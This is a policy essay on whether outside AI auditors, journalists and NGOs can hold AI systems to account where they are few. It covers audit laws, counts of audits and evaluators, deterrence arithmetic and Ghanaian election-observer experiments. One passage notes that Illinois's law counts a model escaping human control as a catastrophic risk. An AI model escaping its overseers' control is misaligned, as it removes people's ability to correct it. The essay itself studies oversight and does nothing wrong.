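# Whether external AI accountability can function when watchdogs are few and outmatched

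## What AI rules expect of outside watchdogs

External accountability means that outsiders can examine an organisation's conduct, report their findings and trigger consequences. Governments have relied on it for decades in company accounting, pollution control and elections, and lawmakers are now writing it into rules for artificial intelligence (AI). These outsiders, called watchdogs, belong to neither the organisation nor its regulator. They look for wrongdoing and report it, and they include auditors, journalists, academics and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Rule-makers turn to them because companies and ministries seldom report their own failures, and few regulators have the staff or expertise to find them.

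Giving outside watchdogs a role in AI rules only helps if the watchdogs exist. In many countries they are few and poorly funded. Some depend on money from the organisations they check, and some risk prison for what they publish. It is unclear whether external accountability can function there.

In a hypothetical country, the welfare ministry has bought software that gives every claimant a fraud score. Claimants above a cut-off lose their payments until an official reviews their case, and the scores run too high for people with foreign surnames. No firm in the country audits AI, only a handful of reporters cover government technology, none of them full time, and the ministry treats questions about the software as attacks on the state. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in Rotterdam, where a welfare-fraud system was biased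 against immigrants and frequently labelled them as fraudsters. Unlike the hypothetical country, Rotterdam had outsiders able to investigate, and the paper uses the case as an example of an audit by researchers and civil society.

### A chain of four steps

For anything to change in the invented country, someone outside the ministry first has to get access to the software, its data or enough of its decisions to compare them. That person then has to detect the fault and publish it, or at least report it to an authority that can act. Finally, the authority or the public has to impose a consequence, such as a fine, a court order or a cancelled contract.

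The chain fails if any step fails. If each of the four steps succeeds seven times in ten once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chain succeeds about one time in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). If one step never succeeds, neither does the chain, however reliable the other steps are. Training more auditors therefore does very little in a country where the ministry can jail whoever publishes the audit.

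AI is harder to check than a set of accounts, so even an honest watchdog with full access can miss a fault. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most.

### Who does the checking, and who pays

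Hartmann and colleagues define an audit as an empirical study that compares how an algorithmic system performs with how it should behave, "as part of a broader accountability process". The last phrase separates an audit from ordinary research because it means somebody is supposed to answer for the result.

Audits are classified by the auditor's relationship to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation checks its own system. In a second-party audit, it hires a contractor to do so. The big accounting firms sell this service, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that it can become "audit washing", where the contractor caters to the client. A third-party audit is done by independent outsiders who have no contract with the organisation, such as researchers, journalists, NGOs, users or the communities the system affects. Many laws, however, call an audit "third-party" merely because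 a separate firm carries it out, even when the company under audit chooses and pays that firm. Under the stricter definition that is a second-party audit, and the difference matters for almost every AI audit law discussed below.

Professional auditors can see more than other outside watchdogs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check the safety and security claims of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, against non-public information, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Developers now grant such access mostly through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The audited company usually pays, and Brundage and colleagues want other payment models explored urgently.

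The other watchdogs, which are journalists, NGOs and academics, have more freedom but less access. Journalists have no right to inspect a system, but they can protect sources, work from leaked documents and reach a large public in a day. Their money comes from readers, advertisers, owners or grants, and in some countries the state is the biggest advertiser. NGOs, usually funded by donors, gather complaints from people a system has hurt and can take a case to a regulator or a court. Academics can use statistics to show that a pattern is not due to chance. They work slowly, and universities and public research funds pay them, so in the welfare example the government that funds the academic also runs the software. Without special access, all three must rely on publicly available information, as most outside assessments of frontier AI do today. Brundage and colleagues consider such assessments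 valuable but insufficient.

Few of these watchdogs can cover the whole chain alone. A contract auditor may find the bias but have no right to publish it, and a reporter may have no way to find it. None of them can levy a fine. That last step requires regulatory capacity, which means a public authority with the staff, skill, money, legal powers and political freedom to enforce the rules. Outsiders can give such an authority information it lacks, but they cannot easily make it willing to use that information.

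### Police patrols, fire alarms and a third seat at the table

The best-known argument that outsiders can do much of a regulator's monitoring is about the US Congress. Critics had complained that Congress did so little active monitoring of federal agencies that it was neglecting its duty to supervise them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, answered that Congress was supervising them in a different way. They distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators go out and inspect what agencies do, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators set up procedures for other people to report problems and then respond. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* lists these people as whistleblowers, interest groups, constituents and others with allegations of waste, fraud or abuse. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time and effort, because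 the people harmed find the problems and nobody has to inspect agencies that are behaving well.

Oversight then depends on someone sounding the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) summarise the 1984 argument as holding that disaffected interests will "invariably" do so. They also point out that political scientists know little about the next step, an individual legislator's decision to intervene. In the terms of the chain, the theory largely assumes detection and publication, and the consequence depends on a separate choice by somebody else.

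The assumption was reasonable enough for Washington in the 1980s. A trade association or union hurt by an agency decision will usually know about it and have a lawyer. But a claimant whose payment stops may not know that a score exists, let alone that it is higher for people with names like hers. She can complain about the missing money but not about bias, which only shows up when someone compares many cases.

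A second body of theory gives outsiders a stronger role. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) starts from the dilemma that regulation works best when an agency and a firm deal with each other repeatedly and learn to cooperate, but the same closeness encourages capture, in which the agency comes to serve the firm. The standard remedies are to limit officials' discretion, have each agency oversee several industries and rotate its staff, but all of these also damage cooperation.

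Their model is a repeated game. In each round the firm can comply or evade, and the agency can be lenient or strict. Leniency towards a compliant firm is mutual cooperation; strictness towards an evasive one is mutual defection. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a partner who cooperates, P for the payoff when both defect, and S for the payoff from cooperating with a partner who defects, so that T is larger than P and P larger than S. Capture means that the agency gives some weight α to the firm's payoff and only 1 − α to its own. If both sides face the same payoffs, the agency's gain from punishing a firm that evades is

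α(P − T) + (1 − α)(P − S).

The first term is negative because punishment hurts the firm, and it becomes more negative as α rises. With the values common in textbook versions of the game (T = 5, P = 1, S = 0), the sum is 1 − 5α, so an agency that gives a fifth of its weight to the firm's interests gains nothing by punishing evasion. These values are only illustrative, but they show that capture need not involve anything close to bribery. Ayres and Braithwaite also find that some capture is harmless or even useful, since it weakens the agency's temptation to punish a firm that complies.

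Their proposed solution, tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third player. The group gets the same information as the regulator, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and can sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator. A firm that has won over the regulator must then win over the group too, and other groups can replace that group if it gives in. Their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* took up the idea, which became a standard reference for giving civil society a role in enforcement.

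They had thought about scarcity, at least in a mild form. One of them had worked at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which could name representatives to the committees that write the country's product standards. It had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees at a time. It declined seats on some others "for the time being" and asked for their drafts and minutes. The standards body still warned the federation when a consumer issue came up, because it expected the federation to find out eventually and cause political trouble. So a small watchdog can influence more committees than it can sit on, if its threat to turn up is believable. For that, it needs a steady flow of papers and the freedom to make trouble, and the invented welfare ministry allows neither.

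The theory was disputed even for rich democracies. The reply *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so giving regulatory powers to public-interest groups is unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite called their own case "purely theoretical" and asked for practical work to find out where it holds.

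Both theories assume that capable outsiders exist and are free to act. Fire-alarm oversight needs people who can recognise a problem and dare to report it. Tripartism needs an organisation with enough staff to take part in regulation and enough independence to make its participation worthwhile. Neither theory explains how a country that lacks such outsiders would get them.

### Where AI rules make the same assumption

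The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, deliberately gives outsiders a role in oversight. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for independent audits every year, and the Act also lets vetted researchers request platform data. Hartmann and colleagues report a concern that platforms could use their market power to capture the auditors. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (July 2026) describes these audits as part of the same trend as the newest American law.

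The EU's AI Act, which would apply to the welfare software, requires much less outside checking. It treats systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. In the text adopted in 2024, the provider of such a system generally assesses its own conformity before putting it on the market, and Hartmann and colleagues found no provision giving researchers or civil society access to the model or its data. Article 85 does allow anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to a market surveillance authority. This is nearly pure "fire alarm" enforcement, which depends on complaints and therefore on someone working out from the outside what is wrong with the system.

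In the United States the states have moved first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois went further. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026) reported it as the first in the country to demand yearly independent third-party audits. (New York City already had a narrower audit rule for automated hiring tools.)

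From 2028, Illinois's AI safety law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to retain an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each year, the auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

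Of the links in the chain, the Illinois law is strongest on access and detection. The company makes its own redactions before publication, and any consequence depends on a single elected official, the attorney general. An NGO that finds the published report alarming can write to the attorney general but cannot bring a case under the Act. The auditor is nominally a third party, but the developer hires it. The law also would not cover a typical welfare-scoring system, because it deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes human control.

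Other states are working on the supply of auditors. California's governor signed two laws setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported on 11 September. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 survey by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, one law requires a state agency to convene working groups on auditing standards, and the other bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The Massachusetts Senate passed a provision for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill lacks it. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to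 require independent AI evals* (2026) reported that the two chambers were still negotiating in early December, with the session due to end on 5 January.

These states' decisions may have effects beyond their borders. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out its frontier-AI law to affect AI governance around the world, which would include countries with no auditors to register.

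The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a single national standard for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In August, one member was still pressing for a September committee session on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Because the sponsors want to avoid state rules that differ from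 one another, a federal law could override the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit is due.

In 2023, well before these bills, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, asked the public how to hold AI systems to account. It reported on the answers in March 2024. Respondents warned that too few people were able to evaluate AI and that auditors could become captive to the companies that hire them. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditing, including money for training and research and help with access to systems. It also wanted the government to learn to run evaluations itself in case outside auditors fall short.

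## How few watchdogs there are, and why

The easiest way to count AI watchdogs is to count what they publish. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) did this in July 2026 for the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia), where most of the world's people live. They looked for second- and third-party audits and assessments of AI systems already in use on real people, and found fewer than twenty published in ten years. On their strictest definition, there were between ten and fifteen.

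The paper defines an audit as a structured, independent evaluation of one specific system, deployed or close to deployment, that examines training data, behaviour or impacts and produces documented findings. This definition excludes journalism, advocacy and general reviews of a country's readiness for AI, so a newspaper's exposure of the welfare ministry's biased scores would not count. The total also leaves out audits that their sponsors kept secret. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, has completed two of these, including one on a national child-welfare system.

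The total is hard to reproduce from the cases in the paper, because only six published studies look like audits in the strict sense. Eticas did one itself, on Robot Laura, software that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its high-risk predictions were right for 68% of the men and 39% of the women. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, from its published method, and found contaminated training data. Court-appointed experts examined the facial recognition system that Buenos Aires used to find fugitives. Officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. The other three are Indian academic studies of commercial face and speech recognition services. Galdon Clavell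 and Magaard found no published audits in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

A more generous count that included lighter assessments would come to thirty-odd. GobLab, a university laboratory in Chile, has published summaries of more than a dozen of these, and Eticas did thirteen in Africa and Asia-Pacific with the German aid agency GIZ.

That is still very small compared with the number of systems. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. If the three Latin American audits above all concern systems on that list, outsiders have checked about 1.3% of them. Including Chile's assessments would raise the share to 6 or 7%. The list is incomplete, so the true share may well be lower, although some of the 234 may no longer be in use, which the researchers often could not determine.

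Galdon Clavell and Magaard also compare their count with a figure from the United Kingdom, where a 2024 government study identified 524 firms selling AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and how organisations manage them. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because only 84 of those firms specialise in AI assurance, and firms that sell assurance need not publish anything. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted published work, and a count of published British audits might be low too. A 2022 survey of the auditing field, which the paper cites, found that only 37% of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

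Eticas also has an interest in the answer. It sells audits through a commercial arm, much of the work it counts is its own, and its paper ends by asking funders to require independent evaluation. This interest is more of a reason to be careful with its explanation of the shortage than with its count, because anyone could refute the count by producing the missing audits.

### Few official bodies to report to

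A watchdog also needs someone to take its findings to. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) looked at what governments have built. A researcher for each of 135 countries answered up to 382 questions using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, and a separate team reviewed the answers. The scores combine government policy, civil society activity and background conditions such as the rule of law. The Index does not assess individual AI systems or companies, and it covers only countries where the project could recruit suitable researchers.

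They found independent oversight bodies in 28 countries. These bodies belong to the state, so they are not watchdogs in the sense used here, but they are the natural place for an NGO to send its evidence. In the other 107 countries, an NGO would have to try a general regulator or a court. Many more countries, 70 in all, had training courses and workshops.

For the Index, Adams and colleagues checked whether each country's government had an active framework in each policy area, such as children's rights or public procurement. Where it did, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. (They define the Global South by the United Nations' list of developing economies, which differs slightly from Eticas's grouping.) A training course counts as implementation, so the share of frameworks that anybody enforces is presumably much lower.

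Governments were weakest on their own use of AI. Only 18% of the countries, or about 24, require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. One of the Index's two forewords describes this figure as the share of governments that do disclose, but some may ignore their own rule or disclose without having one. In a country with no such rule, a reporter may have to find out that a welfare score exists before asking whether it is fair.

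The Index also shows that a government can have a clean record because nobody is watching it. Researchers found credible evidence of governments using AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy in 35 countries, including Australia, Canada and Germany as well as Belarus and Myanmar. Adams and colleagues warn that open countries can look worse here because they disclose more, while abuses elsewhere go unreported.

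### Outside evaluators of frontier models

Rich countries are short of watchdogs too. Frontier developers usually publish a "system card" with each model, describing the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation in 75 of these documents to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by outside organisations. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and the developers fund some of them. The real network of evaluators and funders may look different, because they do not disclose everything.

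METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what new models can do and what risks they pose, is one of the most prominent of these outsiders. It had 35 staff in the summer of 2026, according to a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). It works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and governments, companies and religious groups have also asked it for help. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If METR had not grown much since the summer, about a sixth of its staff was working with one developer.

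Many of the other evaluators are also small. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding "brittle and unsustainable". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that companies ask for results on "razor-thin" deadlines, and that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few of them. Big consulting firms can also provide capacity. Anthropic has worked with Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice, although the same paper reports early tensions over who may publish the findings.

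In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter warning that AI may be developing faster than people can control it. These signatories alone outnumber METR's entire staff by about 37 to 1, though not all of them are safety researchers.

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes with their own evaluators. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget in the international network of these institutes at $10 million and the average staff at a few dozen, without citing a source. If that is right, the network's eleven members have about $110 million in total. Corporations invested about $582 billion in AI in 2025, according to a Stanford estimate that Adams and colleagues use, so the institutes have roughly one dollar for every 5,000 that companies invest. Only two of the members, Kenya and Singapore, are in the Global South. None of the institutes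 has a mandate to examine deployed systems, so the welfare software would be outside their remit even if they had the staff.

### How many would be enough

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how many people a government would need to audit advanced AI. They compared nine existing auditing regimes, eight American and one European. They rated each industry on how badly it could harm outsiders, how well people understand its risks, how sensitive the information is and how costly it is to verify compliance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where these ratings were high and where a few firms dominated the market.

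They then counted the public staff who work on audits in seven of the regimes and scaled each number to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

scaled staff = actual staff × ($25 billion ÷ size of the audited industry).

| Auditing regime | Public staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
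| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | under 30 | 0–20% |
| Telecom devices | under 30 | under 30 | 20–40% |
| Accounting | under 30 | under 30 | 70–90% |

How many public auditors a country needs depends almost entirely on which industry AI resembles. Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds if AI's risks stay high and uncertain and a few developers dominate. They expect some audits to require up to a dozen people for a single threat.

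The paper rightly calls these figures rough approximations. The nuclear estimate multiplies 40 people by between 30 and 50 because the industry they audit is so small. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much auditing an industry needs, as the paper concedes. Even by this method, today's figure should be higher, because worldwide corporate investment in AI nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, by the Stanford estimate. The low figures also don't show that a handful of auditors can cover an industry. Accounting needs few public staff because private firms do most of the auditing. A country with neither private AI auditors nor a well-staffed regulator can't copy that arrangement.

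Even the lower end of "hundreds" is several times METR's size, and the estimate covers only advanced general-purpose models in one large, rich country. Overseeing welfare scores, hospital software and police cameras would take more people.

### Grants that can stop

Outside the frontier labs, much of this work depends on aid and philanthropy. Every project in Eticas's Global South record relied on funding from a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme. The Global Index runs largely on Canadian and British public money. Cuts to foreign aid can therefore reduce funding for AI watchdogs even when donors make them for reasons unrelated to AI.

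The biggest cut came in January 2025, when the United States froze most of its foreign aid. It shut down its aid agency, USAID, that July. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, reported in February 2025 that USAID had supported 6,200 journalists and 707 independent news outlets in 2023, and that Congress had set aside about $268 million for independent media in 2025. Later that month, Britain announced it would cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

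These numbers show who was exposed to the American cut, not how many outlets closed. Probably few of the 6,200 journalists covered AI. But a story about welfare software is likely to begin with a local reporter who notices that payments have stopped. Many of the reporters who are free to write that story work in newsrooms funded by foreign grants.

Some new funding has since arrived. Galdon Clavell and Magaard list Current AI, a public-interest initiative that started with $400 million in 2025, and Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that has pledged $500 million over five years. So far the grants have gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism and education, which may help NGOs and reporters, but very little of the money seems to pay for anyone to test deployed systems.

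### Skill, demand or bargaining power

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, thinks the main problem is a lack of skilled people. She told Business Insider that METR can already raise the money it needs and would like to be many times larger, but cannot find the staff. It offers up to $503,000 a year. Stein and colleagues, who use market salaries to measure how rare a skill is, rate a nuclear cybersecurity analyst earning about a quarter of that ($122,000) as moderately specialised.

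Other evidence suggests that the people exist but work for the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes moving from Anthropic to METR. Chris Painter, METR's president, says its salaries are close to those at the companies but come without shares, and expects more of their employees to move across if governments set up a clear regulatory system. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) attributes a run of good hires to "strong interest from candidates", which is slightly at odds with Barnes's complaint. Perhaps METR can fill some posts but not the most specialised ones.

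The skills explanation is less convincing for deployed systems. Eticas's team checked Robot Laura with 2,874 hospital records and a publicly available toolkit, and the Salta audit needed only a university laboratory and a published description of the method. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that small teams did all of their Global South work on modest budgets, but they attribute the low cost to having already done several hundred audits and assessments. A new group in a country with no auditors would lack that experience, though it could use their published methods.

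They say watchdogs are few because nobody has to pay for the work. "Capacity follows funded demand," they write, and no one with power over AI systems deployed in the Global South is required to have them checked. They point to American securities law in the 1930s, which created the modern financial audit industry out of almost nothing. In the thirteen assessments with GIZ, the development teams willingly shared code and data, but a team that fixed every problem gained no certificate, contract or better access to funding. Governments are not filling the gap. Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 and gives less than 0.5 percent of that, under $22 million, to oversight and governance.

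Frontier developers have been in much the same position. Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing* and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". Illinois will start requiring them to do so in 2028. If new audit firms appear and hire good people before then, that would be decent evidence for the demand explanation.

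There is already some evidence against the simple version of Galdon Clavell and Magaard's claim that the gap is at root a funding problem. Research they cite found that fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York City's rule on hiring tools had published the required bias audit. A legal duty does not create much demand for audits if companies can ignore it. Money is not always enough either. Amnesty International had the resources and the will to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to decide who gets welfare, but it was refused access and could publish only its methodology and its human rights findings. Later in the paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint", because a warning is useless to an agency with no staff to act on it. This is hard to reconcile with their claim about funding, unless the funding is meant to cover the agency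 as well as the auditor.

Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a large funder of AI projects, gives a different reason in a foreword to the Global Index. He argues that countries in the Global South have weak AI rules because they lack bargaining power, since "they must regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace". He rejects the usual explanation, that they lack legal skill, and cites Peru's broad and binding AI rules. In the Global South, binding instruments covered 22% of the policy areas that had an active framework, against 58% in the North. Dhar is writing about weak rules more than about missing auditors, but nobody has to admit an auditor unless a binding rule requires it.

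The European Union's record supports him. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability that Adams and colleagues recorded since their first edition. The EU's member states could bargain as one large market. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that a small country that imports its software may have nobody to question when the documentation is in one jurisdiction and the training process in another.

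Governments also hide their own systems, which bargaining power does not explain. A ministry can publish a list of the algorithms it uses without any leverage over a foreign company, but more than four in five of the countries in the Index, including rich ones, do not require ministries to do so. Many governments would rather not be watched, and some persecute people who try to watch them.

Dhar and Eticas also agree more than they first appear to. In his foreword, Dhar admits that funders have preferred training courses and conferences to work that challenges power. Galdon Clavell and Magaard name his foundation among the funders that, as far as they know, do not make independent evaluation a condition of grants. In the Index's other foreword, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme lists financing, technical capacity and bargaining power together.

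The bottleneck most likely differs from place to place. At the frontier, it is mostly a shortage of specialists, whom the companies can outbid everyone else to hire. For ordinary deployed systems, it is more often that no one is required to pay for an audit or let the auditor in. A modest grant could probably fund a team able to test the invented ministry's welfare scores, but the ministry could still turn that team away.

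## How much misconduct a small number of checks can deter

With so few watchdogs, most AI systems will go through any given year without an outside check. A handful of checks can still influence the organisations that escape them, provided those organisations think they may be next and have something to lose. Economists treat this as a sum. An organisation complies with a rule when

coverage × chance of detection × chance of penalty × size of penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

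Coverage is the share of systems that somebody checks. The chance of detection is how likely a check is to find a violation where there is one, and the chance of penalty is how likely a finding is to lead to punishment.

Suppose a contractor gains $100,000 by skipping a bias test that the law requires for welfare software, and the penalty is $1 million. A check has a 50% chance of exposing the omission, and the regulator punishes half of the omissions that checks expose. If watchdogs check 20% of systems, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $1 million = $50,000, which is less than the contractor gains by cheating. At 40% coverage the expected penalty equals the gain, so the contractor is better off complying only if watchdogs check more than 40% of systems.

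Few AI watchdogs come close to 40% coverage. At the 1.3% estimated above for public algorithms in Latin America, the expected penalty in this example would be about 3. The penalty itself would have to exceed 30,000, or 300 times the gain, to deter the contractor.

Because the terms multiply, a country short of auditors can compensate by raising another term. If the regulator punished every violation detected, 20% coverage would be enough to break even. But if it punished only one finding in twenty, which is plausible where penalties for AI violations are weak, the expected penalty would be 25 even if every system were checked. Detection can also collapse, as it did among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, until researchers had other people repeat a sample of their readings.

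The calculation is a simplification. It uses the true odds of getting caught, but deterrence depends on the odds the organisation believes. It leaves out shame and lost elections unless someone puts a figure on them. It also assumes that someone chose to break the rule, which is often untrue when an AI system breaks it.

### Finding one faulty system among thousands

Deterring misconduct takes many more checks than finding out whether it exists. If 5% of systems are faulty, one random check has a 95% chance of landing on a sound system, and the chance that *n* checks all land on sound ones is about 0.95ⁿ. With 59 checks, that chance is just under 5%, so the chance of hitting at least one faulty system is about 95%. This is true whether the country has a thousand systems or a hundred thousand.

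Even fewer checks are needed when the list of systems is short. If 12 of Latin America's 234 documented public algorithms were faulty, 51 checks would be enough. These figures assume that checking a faulty system always reveals the fault. If it does so only half the time, 119 checks are needed instead of 59.

The chance of finding a faulty system depends on the number of checks, whereas deterrence depends on the share of systems checked. With 59 checks in a country with 100 systems, the contractor's expected penalty would be about 148, and it would comply. With the same 59 checks in a country with 10,000 systems, the expected penalty would be 1.5. The checks would still almost certainly find a faulty system, but nearly every operator could safely ignore them.

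The 59 checks would still be worth doing, and a tiny watchdog could carry them out. If they find no faults, the share of faulty systems is probably below 5%. If they find six faulty systems, the share is probably between 5% and 20%, and a ministry could no longer dismiss a scandal as an isolated case.

Election observers rely on the same principle in quick counts, also known as parallel vote tabulations. An observer group sends volunteers to a random sample of polling stations to watch the count and report each station's result by phone or text message. The group then projects the overall result, often within hours, and compares it with the official one. If a candidate's share varies between stations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a sample of 1,000 stations will usually come within about 1.2 points of the true average. That is precise enough to expose an invented landslide,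 but not to call a race as close as Ghana's 2008 presidential run-off, in which fewer than 50,000 votes separated the candidates.

A quick count needs a full list of polling stations, because every station must have a known chance of selection. If the list omits 500 remote stations where officials stuff the ballot boxes, no sample drawn from it can include them, and the projection will be wrong however many volunteers take part. The same problem arises if volunteers skip the stations with bad roads. Electoral commissions usually have a full list of stations, but few governments have a similar list of AI systems, and the public registers of algorithms that do exist are often incomplete.

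### Where the fraud went in Ghana

Even checks that deter misconduct in one place may only push it to another. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Ghana, because researchers there twice decided by lottery where election observers would go.

In 2008 Ghana's Electoral Commission expected to register 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. The provisional roll then had more names than the country had adults, by the official estimate. Some people had registered again only because they had lost their cards, but both main parties also ferried supporters to registration centres. Extra names let a party add votes on election day without producing a suspiciously high turnout.

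For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln worked with the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers, an umbrella group of Ghanaian civil society organisations. They randomly chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, they sent observers to about a quarter of the electoral areas, the small units that make up a constituency. The observers arrived unannounced, stayed an hour or two on the first visit and filled in a one-page checklist. They had no power to intervene. False registration carries up to a year in prison, but Ghana almost never prosecutes it, so the observers should have made no difference if the legal penalty were the only deterrent.

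Between 2004 and 2008 the rolls grew by about 26% on average. Within the 13 constituencies, the rolls grew 3.5 percentage points less in areas with an observer than in areas without one. The parties presumably feared exposure more than prison, since they wanted both to win and to appear honest. But an area's rolls grew 2.7 percentage points more for each observed area within 5 kilometres, which is consistent with party agents warning one another and driving supporters to the next centre.

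There was also a wider effect, though the evidence for it is weaker. Even unobserved areas with no observed neighbour grew 4.1 points less than areas in the 26 constituencies without observers, perhaps because word got around. Adding the estimates together gives this picture:

| Electoral area | Growth of the roll, compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observed, no observed area within 5 km | 7.6 points less |
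| Observed, one observed area within 5 km | 5.9 points less |
| Unobserved, one observed area within 5 km | 1.4 points less |

By the same estimates, an unobserved area with two observed neighbours would have grown 1.3 points more than if the observers had never come.

Accounts disagree about the net effect. *Spillover Effects of Observers in Ghana*, Zimmerman and Young's summary of the experiment, says that displacement "negated" the reduction, but the figures it lists show less growth overall. Ichino and Schündeln themselves say that displacement cancelled only part of the reduction. They estimate that the 13 constituencies would have had 4,600 more registrations without the observers.

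So the observers did reduce the total, but only by 4,600, about 3% of the growth in those constituencies' rolls. Extended to all of Ghana, the estimate comes to 87,000 registrations, more than the winning margin in the run-off. Ichino and Schündeln warn that their constituencies were not representative and that the effects might change at that scale.

The second experiment took place on election day in 2012, in 60 constituencies. Nobody outside the observer coalition knew which polling stations would have an observer until the stations opened. The observers covered roughly 9%, 15% or 24% of the stations in a constituency. Hanson, in *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, gives these figures as 30%, 50% and 80%, but Ofosu (2019), in *Do Fairer Elections Increase the Responsiveness of Politicians?*, explains that those were shares of a sample containing 30% of the stations. The lower figures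 are much closer to what a small watchdog could manage.

The researchers looked for ballot boxes with more ballots than voters and polling stations with more votes than registered voters, both of which they could also measure at unobserved stations. According to Hanson, observed stations were about 60% less likely to have fraud. Where there were many observers, fraud involving more votes than registered voters rose by a modest 13% at the stations they did not visit.

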